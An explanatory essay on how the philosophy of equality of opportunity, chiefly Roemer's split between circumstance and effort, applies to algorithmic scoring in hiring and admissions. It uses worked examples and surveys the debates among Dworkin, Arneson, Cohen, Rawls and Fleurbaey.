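# Separating effort from circumstance in algorithmic decisions about people

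## Effort, circumstance and equality of opportunity

Equality of opportunity is the principle that people's outcomes may differ because of what they do, but not because of disadvantages for which nobody should hold them responsible. The economists Roemer and Trannoy, in *Equality of Opportunity*, say that it exists when policies compensate people for disadvantageous circumstances, so that outcomes depend only on things for which people can be considered responsible. Philosophers have argued for half a century over what people should be held responsible for. The argument has since reached computer science, because employers, banks and universities use predictive models to decide whom to hire, lend to or admit. Researchers have tried to turn the principle into rules for those models.

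Ruth and Tom are applying for the last trainee post at an accounting firm. Their CVs list the same degree and grades, and they got the same result on the firm's numeracy test. Ruth's parents are solicitors who paid for a private school, a maths tutor and her rent at university. Tom's school taught no advanced mathematics, and he worked night shifts in a warehouse throughout his degree, a job he left off his CV. The firm ranks applicants by an automated score. Should Ruth and Tom get the same score?

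A score of this kind is based on records of past employees. Each record contains features (facts about the employee, such as grades and test results) and a label (the result the firm wants to predict, such as a good appraisal after two years). An algorithm fits a formula linking the features to the label. For a new applicant, the formula might return a score of 0.7, meaning an estimated 70 percent chance of a good appraisal. The firm then makes offers to applicants who score above a threshold, or starts with the highest scorer and works down until the posts are filled.

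If the features leave out family background, Ruth and Tom get identical scores because their inputs are identical. Adding background can make their scores differ, in a direction that depends on the past records. If earlier recruits from poorer homes got worse appraisals than equally qualified colleagues, for whatever reason, a model fitted for accuracy will tend to score Tom below Ruth. So a firm that adds background to the data doesn't necessarily make allowance for it.

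### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the economist John Roemer. In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer (2002) writes a person's outcome as a function *u*(*C*, *e*, *φ*) of circumstances *C*, effort *e* and policy *φ*. The outcome *u* is the *objective*, the good whose distribution is at issue. Here it is a trainee post, but elsewhere it may be income, a loan or years of life.

*Circumstances* are the aspects of a person's environment and actions that are beyond his control, or for which society does not wish to hold him responsible. *Effort* is everything for which society does wish to hold him responsible, so it can include much more than hard work. In one of Roemer's examples, the objective is life expectancy, and effort means exercising, eating well and not smoking. People who share the same circumstances form a *type*. If the firm lists only parental occupation as a circumstance,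 Tom's type contains every applicant whose parents do the same kind of work as his. The *policy* is what the decision maker uses to influence outcomes, such as a government's school budget or the accounting firm's model and threshold.

The word "wish" matters in those definitions because Roemer requires a society, or somebody acting for it, to draw a *boundary* between circumstance and effort, not to find out what Tom could really control. People with different moral views will draw that boundary in different places.

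The boundary between effort and circumstance depends on some idea of *desert*, meaning what a person ought to receive because of what they did or are. Desert is easy to confuse with merit. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter from a textbook on machine learning, defines merit by the institution's goals, so an applicant has merit for an employer to the extent that he or she is likely to advance the employer's goals. Desert depends instead on what people have done. A student who worked hard for high grades may deserve a job more than one who skipped classes, even if both would serve the employer equally well. Ruth and Tom have equal merit for the accounting firm, as far as the CV goes. Whether they are equally deserving depends on how one judges the tutor and the night shifts.

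### Three conceptions, one case

Under *formal* equality of opportunity, anyone may apply and the firm chooses the applicant with the best relevant qualifications. (The political philosopher John Rawls called this conception formal, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* calls it "meritocratic" and uses "formal" for a looser family of ideas about open competition.) Ruth and Tom tie under this conception, so the firm can toss a coin or look for another qualification relevant to the work.

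Background can still influence a decision through an inaccurate test. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) argue in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* that formal equality of opportunity also requires a test to be equally accurate for different social groups. Their example is the SAT, the American college entrance test, which overstates the college potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and understates that of students who cannot. If tutoring lifted Ruth's numeracy result above her real ability, a defender of the formal conception would have good reason to correct for it. The discussion from here on concerns the harder case, in which the CV is accurate and the two really are equally good at the job.

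Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, gave the standard objection in 1962. He imagined a society whose prestigious warrior class, once recruited only from rich families, now admits anyone who is strong enough. The rich still win every place because everyone else is undernourished. The poor are now allowed to compete, but it is hard to believe that much has changed for them. Arif Khan and colleagues add that the damage accumulates, because the winner of one fair contest gets training and experience and enters the next better qualified, while the loser falls further behind.

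*Rawlsian* equality of opportunity, which Rawls called "fair", keeps the open competition but also requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social class. Tom reached Ruth's level from a worse school and with less time to study, so he probably had more talent or more drive. If so, in a society that met Rawls's condition, he would have entered the competition with a better CV than Ruth.

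This does not mean that the firm should now prefer Tom. Rawls was writing about the institutions that form people, especially schools, and his remedy would have applied when Tom was six. *Relative notions of fairness* makes the same point about what it calls the broad view, under which government intervenes and taxpayers pay. The chapter also describes a middle view, under which the selector must discount differences produced by past injustice or misfortune and bear the burden of doing so. This middle view gives the firm more reason to adjust a score than Rawls's view does.

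The adjustment raises the question of whether to count native talent or current ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tall, well-coordinated athlete who has never played basketball. He may have more native talent than anyone on the team, but he is still not qualified to join it. Similarly, an accounting firm that selected for native aptitude would hire some people who could not yet do the accounts. Tom is an easy case in this respect because he can already do them.

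*Luck egalitarianism* goes further than Rawls. On this view, unequal prospects are acceptable only when they result from people's own responsible choices, and inborn talent is as much a matter of luck as having rich parents. Suppose Tom kept pace with Ruth because he was born with an unusual talent for numbers, while she studied harder than he did. A Rawlsian would count Tom's talent as a legitimate advantage, but a luck egalitarian would set it aside, along with Ruth's tutor, and compare what each of them did with what they had. Ruth may then come out ahead.

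According to the Stanford entry, luck egalitarians usually care about how well whole lives go, and can accept unequal chances at a particular job if overall prospects are equal. A firm that applies their principle to a single trainee post is using it for a much narrower question than the one it was meant to answer.

Roemer, as reported in *Relative notions of fairness*, describes the disagreement as one over when the competition starts, meaning the point in life from which people are responsible for how they compare with others. Someone who thinks it had already started at school will take the two records as they stand and treat Ruth and Tom alike. Someone who thinks it starts only when they apply for a first job will discount advantages that Ruth gained before then, such as the tutor, and make some allowance for Tom. The same person may choose a different starting point for a university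 place than for a senior job, since applicants for the senior job have had years to show what they can do.

### From Dworkin to Roemer

Disputes in the short history of luck egalitarianism explain why Roemer's version is the one people try to compute.

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, began it with two articles in 1981. He separated *option luck*, the result of a gamble that a person could have anticipated and declined, from *brute luck*, which is all other luck. Buying a share that then rises is good option luck, while being hit by a meteorite that nobody could have predicted is bad brute luck. Dworkin wanted to equalise resources, including endowments that people did not choose, and to hold people responsible for their preferences. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), a notice in the *Philosophical Review*, gives his formula that a just distribution is "ambition-sensitive" but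 not "endowment-sensitive". In Ruth's case, her schooling is an endowment and her wish to become an accountant is an ambition.

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, objected that social and biological factors shape people's preferences, including their ambitions, so people can be at most partly responsible for them. He proposed to equalise opportunities for welfare, by which he meant the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after careful and well-informed thought. In his definition, each person at the start of adult life faces a decision tree that contains every available choice, its possible outcomes, the further choices these lead to, and so on to the end of life. Each possible life has an expected level of preference satisfaction. Two people have equal opportunity if the best course open to each has the same expected value, the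 second-best courses also match, and so on down the ranking.

Arneson saw that equal decision trees are not enough, since people also differ in whether they know their options, choose well among them and have the strength of character to persist. So he required the options to be *effectively* equivalent. Options meet this standard if people are equally able to handle them, if the options differ by just enough to make up for unequal ability, or if people are themselves responsible for the inequality in ability. If nobody at Tom's school mentioned accountancy, a formal right to apply would not meet Arneson's standard.

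In the same year, Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, moved the line again, this time placing it between choice and luck. He imagined a man with paralysed legs whose arms move unusually well but hurt badly afterwards. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without first checking how happy he is, which suggests that they do not care only about welfare. They would also pay for medicine to stop the pain, though his arms lack no capacity, so they cannot care only about resources either. The man could not avoid either misfortune, and Cohen concluded that egalitarians should aim to remove "involuntary disadvantage". He called the resulting ideal equal access to advantage.

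Rawls argued that rewarding desert is impracticable because the effort people are willing to make depends partly on their abilities and the alternatives open to them, and nobody can separate their effort from that good fortune. Cohen replied that not knowing what share of a person's effort merits reward, between 0 and 100 percent, is a poor reason to reward none of it. That seems right, but his reply doesn't show how to find that share.

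Roemer (1993, 1998) agreed that the line between preferences and resources is hard to draw, because family background helps to form preferences. He proposed that each society write its own list of circumstances, then judge people's effort by comparing them only with others of the same background, or "type". If the same record puts Tom near the top of his type and Ruth in the middle of hers, Roemer would say that Tom tried harder. Statisticians can work with such a list and comparison without having to answer a question about free will.

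### The narrower sense in machine learning

Readers who come across "equality of opportunity" in a technical paper should check what it means there. It often refers to a criterion that Moritz Hardt and co-authors published in 2016, which requires equal *true positive rates* across groups. The true positive rate is the share of people with the good outcome whom the model correctly selects. If 100 applicants from poorer homes would have done the job well and the firm makes offers to 50 of them, the rate for that group is 50 percent. If the firm makes offers to 80 of 100 equally suitable applicants from richer homes, it violates the criterion. (A stricter condition, *equalized odds*, also requires equal false positive rates, so that unsuitable applicants from each group have the same chance of a mistaken offer.)

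Requiring equal true positive rates catches a real fault, but it takes the label as given. The label depends on whether people would do well as they are now, regardless of how they came to be that way. In Williams's warrior example, suppose 1,000 rich and 1,000 poor candidates apply, 400 of the rich and 10 of the poor are strong enough, and the selectors accept those 410. The true positive rate is 100 percent in both classes, so the selection passes. Yet the rich take 400 of the 410 places, and the calculation leaves out the undernourishment Williams objected to.

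### What a scoring system has to settle

A firm that wants its score to respect the broader principle must first decide where circumstance ends and effort begins. Parental occupation and schooling probably count as circumstances. Tom's night shifts are harder to classify, since he chose to work them but may have had no other way to pay his rent. No dataset contains the answer, but whoever selects the score's features decides it in practice.

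Next, the firm must measure effort, but it has only grades and test results, which reflect both effort and circumstance. Arif Khan and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the two. They describe a child from a circus family who has a gift for acrobatics and practises hard. Her family notices and teaches her more, and she practises even harder. She would not have her skill without both her upbringing and her own work, and it makes little sense to assign a percentage to each.

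The firm still needs an allocation rule to turn its measurements into offers. It could reserve places for the best applicants of each type, or add points for applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds. Arif Khan and colleagues suggest another option, in which a law firm sets a minimum standard for its paralegals and draws lots among everyone who meets it. They also warn that an employer needs people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified under other circumstances, and that a bank needs borrowers who will repay. Ruth and Tom would do the job equally well, so the firm loses nothing by choosing either. If Tom's score were a few points lower than Ruth's, the firm would give something up by choosing him, and it would have to decide how many points his background is worth.

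## Roemer's method: comparing people with others of the same background

Once someone has chosen an objective and listed the circumstances, Roemer measures each person's effort by their percentile within their type. He then looks for the policy that makes outcomes for people at the same percentile of different types as equal and as high as possible.

Suppose a university has four places and eight applicants, each with one exam score. The objective is a place. The university might count two things as circumstances: whether an applicant's parents have degrees, and whether the applicant's school was strong or weak.

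| | Strong school | Weak school |
|---|---|---|
| Parents with degrees | 90, 80 | 70, 60 |
| Parents without degrees | 75, 65 | 55, 45 |

If the university lists neither, all eight applicants form a single type and the university admits the four with the highest scores. If it lists parental education, there are two types of four. The applicant with 75 is third overall but first among the four whose parents have no degrees, so Roemer would credit her with as much effort as the applicant with 90. The university then admits the top two of each type, to treat equal ranks equally. If it lists schools instead, she ranks third of the four at strong schools and is not admitted. If it lists both, she ranks first of the two in her type and is admitted.

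| Circumstances listed | Scores admitted | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90, 80, 75, 70 | 78.75 |
| Parental education | 90, 80, 75, 65 | 77.5 |
| School | 90, 80, 70, 60 | 75 |
| Both | 90, 75, 70, 55 | 72.5 |

The applicants with scores of 65, 60 and 55 each get in under only one of these lists. The applicant with 65 went to a strong school and has parents without degrees, while the applicant with 60 went to a weak school and has parents with degrees. A university that lists only parental education admits the applicant with 65, and so treats whatever her school added to her score as her own doing. By choosing that list, the university has decided what applicants deserve credit for before measuring anyone's effort.

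The longer list also has a price. If exam scores predict how well students will do, the university gives up about six marks of average quality by listing both circumstances. (It admits equal numbers from each type only because the types are the same size. A type twice as large would get twice as many places. Some American states do something similar when they guarantee university places to the top pupils of each high school.)

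### Why effort is a rank

Roemer (2002) argues that raw amounts, such as hours of study or years of schooling, are worse measures of effort than a percentile because they already contain the effects of circumstance. If a state spends $5,000 a year on every pupil, rich or poor, children from poor areas will still tend to leave school earlier. This pattern comes from beliefs and preferences that the children's surroundings largely formed, such as the belief that staying on at school isn't worthwhile, and no single child produced it.

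Roemer treats the whole distribution of effort within a type, including its average and spread, as one more circumstance, and holds a person responsible only for their rank within it. Roemer and Trannoy call the raw amount the *level* of effort and the rank the *degree* of effort. Suppose effort runs evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. Someone in the disadvantaged type who puts in 1.25 is at the top of their type, while someone in the advantaged type who puts in the same amount is at the 25th percentile of theirs. Roemer would say that the first tried very hard and the second did not.

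In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer (2024) uses the example of Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, and Jill, a black woman from a disadvantaged one. Each earns more than 60 percent of the people in his or her own type. Roemer counts their efforts as equal, even if Jack spent many more hours studying. But he adds that somebody must be able to explain how Jill's circumstances made it harder for her to study, because otherwise their equal ranks would be an arithmetical coincidence.

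Roemer's method partly answers Rawls, who thought nobody could separate effort from the good fortune behind it. Roemer removes the good fortune that everybody in a type shares and credits the rest to the individual. How much good fortune remains in the measure depends on the list of circumstances used to define the types.

### Choosing the policy

Write *v*ₜ(*π*, *φ*) for the outcome of a person at percentile *π* of type *t* under policy *φ*. Roemer begins with a single percentile, say the 60th. It would be a mistake simply to equalise outcomes there, because a policy that left everyone at the 60th percentile equally destitute would pass. He therefore chooses the policy that does best for whichever type comes off worst:

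maximise minₜ *v*ₜ(*π*, *φ*)

where minₜ picks out the lowest value among the types. Economists call this a max-min rule.

The best policy usually differs from one percentile to another. Within a disadvantaged type, extra teachers may help pupils near the bottom most, while university grants may help those near the top most. Roemer offers three compromises and says he has no strong preference among them.

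His usual choice is to find the worst-off type at each percentile, average those minimum outcomes over all percentiles, and pick the policy with the highest average:

maximise ∫₀¹ minₜ *v*ₜ(*π*, *φ*) d*π*

On a graph with one curve for each type, this is the area under the lowest stretches of the curves. Alternatively, the planner can work out the best policy for every percentile separately and average the policies. If the best share of a school budget for poor areas were 70 percent for pupils in the lower half of each type and 50 percent for those in the upper half, poor areas would get 60 percent. The remaining option is to average outcomes within each type first, and then do the best for the type with the lowest average:

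maximise minₜ ∫₀¹ *v*ₜ(*π*, *φ*) d*π*

The planner's choice of policy can depend on whether it averages before or after taking the minimum. Imagine two types, each with equal numbers of people making low and high effort. Under one policy, the first type gets 4 for low effort and 10 for high, while the second gets 6 and 8. Under another policy, both types get 5 for low effort and 8 for high. Roemer's usual objective takes the lower outcome at each effort level and then averages, which gives 6 for the first policy and 6.5 for the second, so it favours the second. Comparing type averages favours the first policy, under which each type averages 7 instead of 6.5. But these averages don't show that people who tried equally hard get different outcomes under the first policy.

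If one type does worst at every percentile, the two calculations agree, and the planner only has to raise that type's average. Roemer and his co-authors found this pattern when they sorted young men in eleven rich countries into three types by their parents' education and compared their incomes.

Roemer describes his usual objective as egalitarian about circumstances and utilitarian about effort. He applies max-min across types and a plain average across percentiles, whereas a pure utilitarian would average over everyone and a planner who applied max-min to individuals would look only at the worst-off person. For the eight applicants, a place can count as 1 and a rejection as 0, with types defined by both circumstances. Admitting the top scorer in each type then gives a minimum of 1 at the upper rank and 0 at the lower, for an average of 0.5. Admitting by raw score gives 0, because at each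 rank at least one type is shut out. Oddly, admitting the *lower* scorer in each type would also give 0.5. Only Roemer's separate assumption that more effort brings a better outcome rules that policy out.

Choosing max-min also commits the planner to a particular degree of concern for the disadvantaged. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, turn that concern into a dial. Their objective is

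*V* = −(1/*θ*) ln Σ *q*ₛ e^(−*θU*ₛ)

where *q*ₛ is the share of the population in type *s*, *U*ₛ is that type's average utility, and *θ* measures aversion to unequal opportunity. As *θ* approaches zero, *V* becomes the ordinary average, and as *θ* grows it approaches the utility of the worst-off type. In their illustration, 80 percent of people have poor parents. These people have a 40 percent chance of earning $2 and otherwise earn $1, while people with rich parents have a 90 percent chance of the higher income. If utility is the logarithm of income, the weight on people with poor parents rises from 80 percent at *θ* = 0 to 85 percent at *θ* = 1 and 96 percent at *θ* = 5.

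Wienand and colleagues ranked American birth cohorts and regions with this objective and found few comparisons that held for all plausible values of *θ*. For example, social mobility fell substantially between people born in the 1950s and those born in the 1960s, but the welfare measure shows no corresponding fall when *θ* is low. So a planner who accepts all of Roemer's framework still has to decide how much unequal opportunity matters.

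### School spending in the United States

Roemer (2002) reports a larger application, developed with the labour economist Julian Betts. They used data on American men who were 16 in the late 1960s, when schools spent about $2,500 per pupil a year in 1989 dollars. They took the wage at 30 as the objective and the division of the same school budget among types as the policy.

When pupils were divided into four types by parental education, equal opportunity required spending $5,360 a year on each pupil with the least educated parents and $1,110 on each pupil with the most educated. This policy would have raised average wages by 2.6 percent but hardly reduced racial inequality. Black men's share of the lowest-paid fifth would have fallen from 38.1 percent to 35.3 percent.

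Betts and Roemer then added race to the list, again with four types. The policy would have given $8,840 to black pupils with less educated parents, $16,260 to black pupils with more educated parents, $2,610 to white pupils with less educated parents and $679 to the remaining white pupils. Average wages would have fallen by about 2 percent. Black pupils with more educated parents would have received the most because they were a small group, and so cheap to subsidise, and because in the data extra money appeared to do very little for the wages of black pupils with less educated parents. They were not the worst-off group.

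The gaps are so wide because wages in these data barely respond to school spending, so raising wages takes a lot of money. Roemer accepts that better estimates might shrink the gaps. The effect of adding race is harder to dismiss, because a planner who left race out would have counted most of the racial difference in wages as a difference in effort.

### What the rank counts as effort

Tax and wage records contain incomes but not effort. To get around this, Roemer assumes that more effort always brings more of the objective, and that within a type, under a given policy, only effort makes outcomes differ. If both assumptions hold, the person at the 60th percentile of a type for income is also at the 60th percentile for effort, so the planner doesn't need to observe effort.

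An economist might object that more effort often makes people worse off, since most people dislike work. Roemer replies that in such a case effort should mean industriousness, a trait that leads some people to work more and end up better off than lazy people with the same opportunities. This makes it true more or less by definition that more effort leaves people better off. It also leaves out what he calls useless effort. For example, an applicant who revised for months from the wrong syllabus gets a low score, and so a low rank. People who think credit should go to trying, rather than to achievement, will object to this.

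The assumption that only effort varies within a type is harder to accept. One applicant may have had a fever on the day of the exam, and another may have happened to practise a question that came up. Ranking applicants within their type counts both accidents as effort. Roemer admits that his method is "wanting" in this respect, and in his later paper he suggests measuring more circumstances. That would account for luck tied to a recordable trait, such as being the youngest in a school year, but not for one-off accidents such as the fever.

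The rank also includes the effects of every circumstance missing from the list. Roemer calls this a conservative move, in the political sense, because it attributes a lot to effort and little to circumstance. The eight applicants show how large the error can be. A common measure of inequality of opportunity is the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between types. Among these applicants, parental education accounts for 31 percent of the variance in scores and schools for 55 percent, for a total of 86 percent. A researcher who knew only about the parents would attribute the other 69 percent to effort, even though schools account for most of it.

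Adding a circumstance splits types into smaller ones, which can raise the variation between types but never lower it. Most economists therefore treat any measured figure as a lower bound on the true inequality of opportunity. Adding a circumstance can also change how a policy is judged. In a study of income taxes that Roemer describes, the Netherlands had a marginal tax rate of 53 percent, above the 47 percent that would best equalise opportunity among types based on parental education. When the researchers added IQ, the best rate rose to 70 percent, so the country appeared to redistribute too little rather than too much.

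The list of circumstances can't grow indefinitely, though, because each type needs enough people for a percentile to be meaningful. Roemer imagines a population of about a million and five circumstances: sex, race, rural or urban upbringing, four levels of parental income and four of IQ. That makes 128 types with around 8,000 people in each, which is enough. Sweden's population register can support more than a thousand types. But a firm with 500 applicants would have about four in each of the 128, and anyone's percentile would depend on who else happened to apply. With both circumstances listed, the applicant with 55 gets a university place by outscoring one other person, who has 45. If that person had scored 56, they would have got the place instead. With one applicant in each type, circumstances would account for all the variation and everyone would have the same rank. Small types can therefore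 make inequality of opportunity look larger than it is, so the lower bound is reliable only when the types are large.

Even then, the method has another weakness. In *Causal bias in measures of inequality of opportunity*, Ackermans (2022) argues that these measures rest on correlations, while the principle concerns what circumstances *cause*. If ambitious pupils choose prestigious schools and also become more productive workers, people from those schools will earn more even if the schools add nothing to wages. A researcher who counts schools as a circumstance will then report unequal opportunity that the schools did not cause. Emigration can have a similar effect. If the hardest-working people from poor regions move abroad, the link between region and income among those who stay will overstate the regions' effect on income.

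Ackermans concludes that economists have read too much into the usual proof. It shows that a short list of circumstances gives a lower figure than a longer list would, but not that either figure is below the share that circumstances really cause. If the strong schools in the admissions example selected pupils for their determination, some of the 20-point gap between the schools' average scores would be due to that determination, and 55 percent would be too high.

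One reply is that ambition is a circumstance too, at least insofar as it helps determine which school a child attends. Ackermans answers that if we keep adding the causes of circumstances to the list of circumstances, people will soon be responsible for little or nothing, and equality of opportunity will become equality of outcome. Some egalitarians might accept that result, but they would no longer need a measure of effort.

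Roemer's position has changed. Ackermans quotes Roemer and Trannoy as holding that a correlation with past circumstances is already relevant for measurement, but in his 2024 paper Roemer requires a theory of how the circumstances cause the outcome. The later position is better because, without such a theory, the university can't tell whether it is compensating applicants for a bad school or penalising others for having worked their way into a good one.

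### Are equal ranks equal efforts?

Even if everybody agreed on the list of circumstances and luck played no part, one could still doubt that the best applicant from one type tried as hard as the best from another. Roemer claims that they tried equally hard, which economists call the Roemer Identification Assumption. Ackermans traces it to a further premise, that the underlying willingness to make an effort has the same distribution in every type. Arif Khan and colleagues find a similar premise, about talent and motivation, behind some common fairness metrics for predictive models.

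The premise fails if people's effort affects which type they belong to. If the strong schools interview children and take the most determined, an applicant from a strong school who scored 65 may be more determined than one from a weak school who scored 55. With both circumstances listed, the university admits the applicant who scored 55 and rejects the one who scored 65.

Roemer would say that the difference between the two groups of pupils is a circumstance, since no pupil controls the make-up of their type. Another of Ackermans's examples counts against that reply. Workers in two occupations earn according to the hours they work. An accident kills everyone in one occupation who was still at work late in the day, mostly people who habitually worked the longest. The survivors now rank higher within their occupation, but they work as they did before, so it would be strange to say that their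 degree of effort had gone up.

Ranks also leave out the size of the differences between people. If three people in one type study for 10, 11 and 12 hours a week, and three in another study for 5, 15 and 40, the person who studies for 12 hours gets the same credit as the one who studies for 40. Roemer can reply that the wide spread in the second type is also a circumstance. Some of it may be, but it is hard to believe that the person who studies for 40 hours is in no way responsible for studying that much.

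These objections are strongest against types that people choose or are selected into, such as schools and occupations. They are weaker against parental education, which a child can't influence, although parents may still pass on traits that affect both their own education and their children's effort. A university that wants to use within-type ranks can therefore justify grouping applicants by parental education more easily than by school, even though schools explain more of the variation in its applicants' scores.

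### Compensation and reward

The economist Marc Fleurbaey separates two demands within equality of opportunity. *Compensation* requires that people who make the same effort end up with the same outcome, whatever their circumstances. *Reward* concerns how much more a person should get for making more effort. One version, natural reward, requires that people in the same circumstances receive the same transfer, so that policy makes up for bad circumstances but does not otherwise change the returns to effort.

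Sometimes a policy can meet both demands. Among the eight applicants, those whose parents have no degrees score exactly 15 points below the others from similar schools at every rank, and those from weak schools score 20 points below those from strong schools with similar parents. If the university adds 15 points for having parents without degrees and 20 for attending a weak school, the top applicants of all four types score 90 and the rest score 80. Everyone in a type gets the same bonus, so extra effort still raises an applicant's score by as much as it did before.

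The demands conflict when circumstances affect how much people gain from effort. For example, suppose two workers earn £10 an hour and two others earn £20, purely because of their backgrounds. In each pair, one works 10 hours and the other 20, so the low-wage workers earn £100 and £200, and the high-wage workers £200 and £400. To equalise the incomes of the two who worked 10 hours, the state must give the low-wage worker £100 more than the high-wage worker. For the two who worked 20 hours, the difference must be £200. Natural reward allows only one transfer for each wage group, so no policy can satisfy it and also equalise incomes within both of these comparisons.

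A state that puts compensation first can pool earnings among workers with equal hours, so that each gets £150 for 10 hours or £300 for 20. Ten extra hours now earn either worker £150, whereas the market paid the low-wage worker £100 for them and the high-wage worker £200.

If the state puts natural reward first, it has to choose a level of effort at which compensation will be exact. Suppose it chooses 10 hours and moves £50 from each high-wage worker to each low-wage worker. The two who worked 10 hours both end up with £150, but of the two who worked 20 hours, the low-wage worker gets £250 and the high-wage worker £350. If it instead chooses 20 hours and moves £100, both 20-hour workers get £300, but at 10 hours the low-wage worker gets £200 and the high-wage worker £100.

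Roemer's usual objective favours compensation, valuing pooling at 225 and either of the flat transfers at 200. But it would also give 225 to a policy that paid £200 for 10 hours and £250 for 20, as long as people kept working the same hours. Roemer's formula therefore doesn't settle how much extra effort should earn, and Fleurbaey's natural reward is one way to settle it. In *Les théories de l’égalité des opportunités de Fleurbaey et de Roemer*, Trannoy argues that the two economists define compensation and responsibility differently but that hybrids of their theories make sense. He also proposes a new principle of natural reward.

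Roemer writes that the left stresses compensation for disadvantage and the right stresses the returns to effort, and he associates talk of desert with the right. But a planner on either side needs some view about reward. If good schools helped hard-working pupils more than idle ones, the gap between pupils of the same rank in strong and weak schools would widen towards the top, and no flat bonus would close it at every rank. A bonus large enough for the best pupils from weak schools would put less hard-working pupils from those schools ahead of their counterparts from strong schools, and the university would have to decide whether they deserved to be ahead.

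## Which traits count as circumstance, and the views of desert behind the choice

Roemer leaves each society to decide what counts as circumstance, and philosophers have proposed several tests for making that decision. Most of the tests give the same result in easy cases, such as a parent's occupation, but they give different results for traits that people partly chose, chose as children, or would not give up if they could.

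### The rival tests

The most familiar test is control. Cohen asks whether a person with a disadvantage could have avoided it or could now overcome it. If they could have avoided it, they have no claim on other people. If they could not have avoided it but could overcome it now, they can ask for help with the cost of overcoming it, but not for compensation instead unless compensation would be cheaper. So an applicant whose school taught no statistics might have a claim to a free statistics course, but not to a permanent bonus on their score.

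Arneson holds people responsible for the foreseeable results of their voluntary choices from the start of adulthood. He makes allowance for unequal ability, and in a 1995 postscript he extends that allowance to willpower. If two people differ only in inborn willpower and both try in good faith to act sensibly, he thinks they should be able to expect equally good lives, even if one gives in to temptation more often.

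Dworkin distinguishes ambitions from endowments and counts physical and mental powers as endowments. He makes an exception for cravings that people wish they did not have, treating them as handicaps. In Cohen's reconstruction, people must bear the cost of preferences they identify with but can get help with those they disown.

Cohen suspects that this line is attractive only because it seems to separate what people chose from what they didn't. He imagines a man who loves a kind of music that is expensive to hear. The man never chose this taste, but because he wouldn't want to lose it and regrets only the price, he would get no help under Dworkin's test. A second man disowns the same taste, but he acquired it after a wise teacher had warned him that it would make him miserable. He would get help under the test, though Cohen doubts that we would be so sympathetic.

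Rawls did not think anyone deserves to be born talented. He still let talent and ambition count in the competition for positions, and used a separate principle to permit unequal incomes only if they benefit the worst off. He was mainly concerned with starting points, and assumed that people enter other social positions voluntarily. Arneson, in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, finds this puzzling, because the distribution of income and wealth results from voluntary choices as much as from unchosen starting points.

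On a view called institutional desert, people deserve whatever they were promised under fair rules. Rawls accepted something like it. According to *Essays on Responsibility Sensitive Egalitarianism*, a doctoral dissertation, he argued that people working under a fair basic structure can legitimately expect payment for labour that is in demand. *Relative notions of fairness* offers a similar reason why diligent students deserve jobs, namely that they had good grounds to believe their work would help them get one. On this view, it doesn't matter where a student's diligence came from, only what the rules were when she acted and whether they were fair.

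Libertarians require no allowance for circumstance. In their view, an employer may hire whomever he likes for any reason, including race, as long as nobody uses violence or theft. Arif Khan and colleagues compare this view to Monopoly, in which players must not cheat but nobody corrects for lucky dice. They deny that the view is a form of equality of opportunity, since it equalises nothing. It still answers the accounting firm's question about Ruth and Tom. Ruth may use whatever her parents honestly paid for, and the firm may choose whether to make an allowance for Tom.

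### Eight hard cases

In the table below, "circumstance" means a selector should make allowance for the trait, and "counts" means the trait may affect who is selected. The philosophers did not discuss most of these cases, so most verdicts are inferences from their tests. Libertarianism has no column because it would not require allowance for any of these traits.

| Trait | Control | Identification | Rawls | Institutional desert |
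|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited ability | Circumstance | Circumstance | Counts | Counts |
| Perseverance | Partly circumstance | Partly circumstance | Counts | Counts |
| Hard work as a child | Circumstance, at least in part | Counts if the ambition was the child's own | Counts | Counts |
| Parental tutoring | Circumstance | Circumstance | Circumstance | Counts if rules that allow it are fair |
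| Religious limits on working hours | Depends how hard it is to leave the faith | Counts | Unclear | Depends on the hours advertised |
| Caring duties | Counts if taken on by choice | Counts | Unclear | Depends on what the employer promised carers |
| Childhood neighbourhood | Circumstance | Circumstance | Circumstance | Counts if rules that ignore it are fair |
| Criminal record from adolescence | Circumstance, at least in part | Counts unless he disowned the impulse | Circumstance if social class explains it | Depends on what the law promised |

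Whether inherited ability counts as circumstance probably makes the most difference, because ability affects nearly everything in an applicant's file. The control test counts it as circumstance, and adding IQ to the list of circumstances was enough to reverse the verdict on Dutch income taxes. An accounting firm that also counted ability as circumstance would have to hire some people who are worse accountants because they were born with less ability. Someone who accepts the control test can still object that the firm's clients matter too. Rawls's principle doesn't require the firm to make allowance for talent, so a Rawlsian doesn't face this problem.

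Perseverance is almost as important, and harder to classify. Arneson admits that it is difficult to separate inborn prudence from the prudence people have gained by working on their characters, for which they should get credit. Under Dworkin's distinction, wanting to finish a degree is an ambition, but being able to stick at it looks like a mental power, and so an endowment. A firm that rewards applicants for finishing a degree rewards both. If it tried to remove the effects of both perseverance and ability from its scores, it would be hard to say what part of an exam mark the candidate was still responsible for.

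Tutoring and neighbourhood are easier to classify as circumstances, at least for children. Calling something a circumstance doesn't mean that anyone should take it away. Roemer says that no society today would support a tax on well-off parents who read a lot to their children. He would instead provide more staff, so that every child has an adult to read to them. A university can likewise make allowance for pupils who had no tutor without wanting to stop others from having one.

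An adult's neighbourhood is less clearly a circumstance, because he may have chosen it. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, an attack on luck egalitarianism, Anderson (1999) cites the philosopher Eric Rakowski, who would hold people responsible for the risk they take by building a house on a flood plain or near the San Andreas fault. Anderson asks whether all Americans must then move to Utah to avoid such risks and qualify for disaster relief. A lender who reasoned like Rakowski could treat a borrower's address as her choice, even if she lives there because she can't afford the rent anywhere else.

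### Religion, care and old convictions

Neither control nor identification explains why an employer should make allowance for religion. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that an objection to religious discrimination can't rest on lack of control over one's religion, and suggests that it could rest on prejudice or disrespect. The identification test even counts against making allowance, because a devout employee identifies with her faith more strongly than with almost anything else and so would have to bear all the disadvantages it brings.

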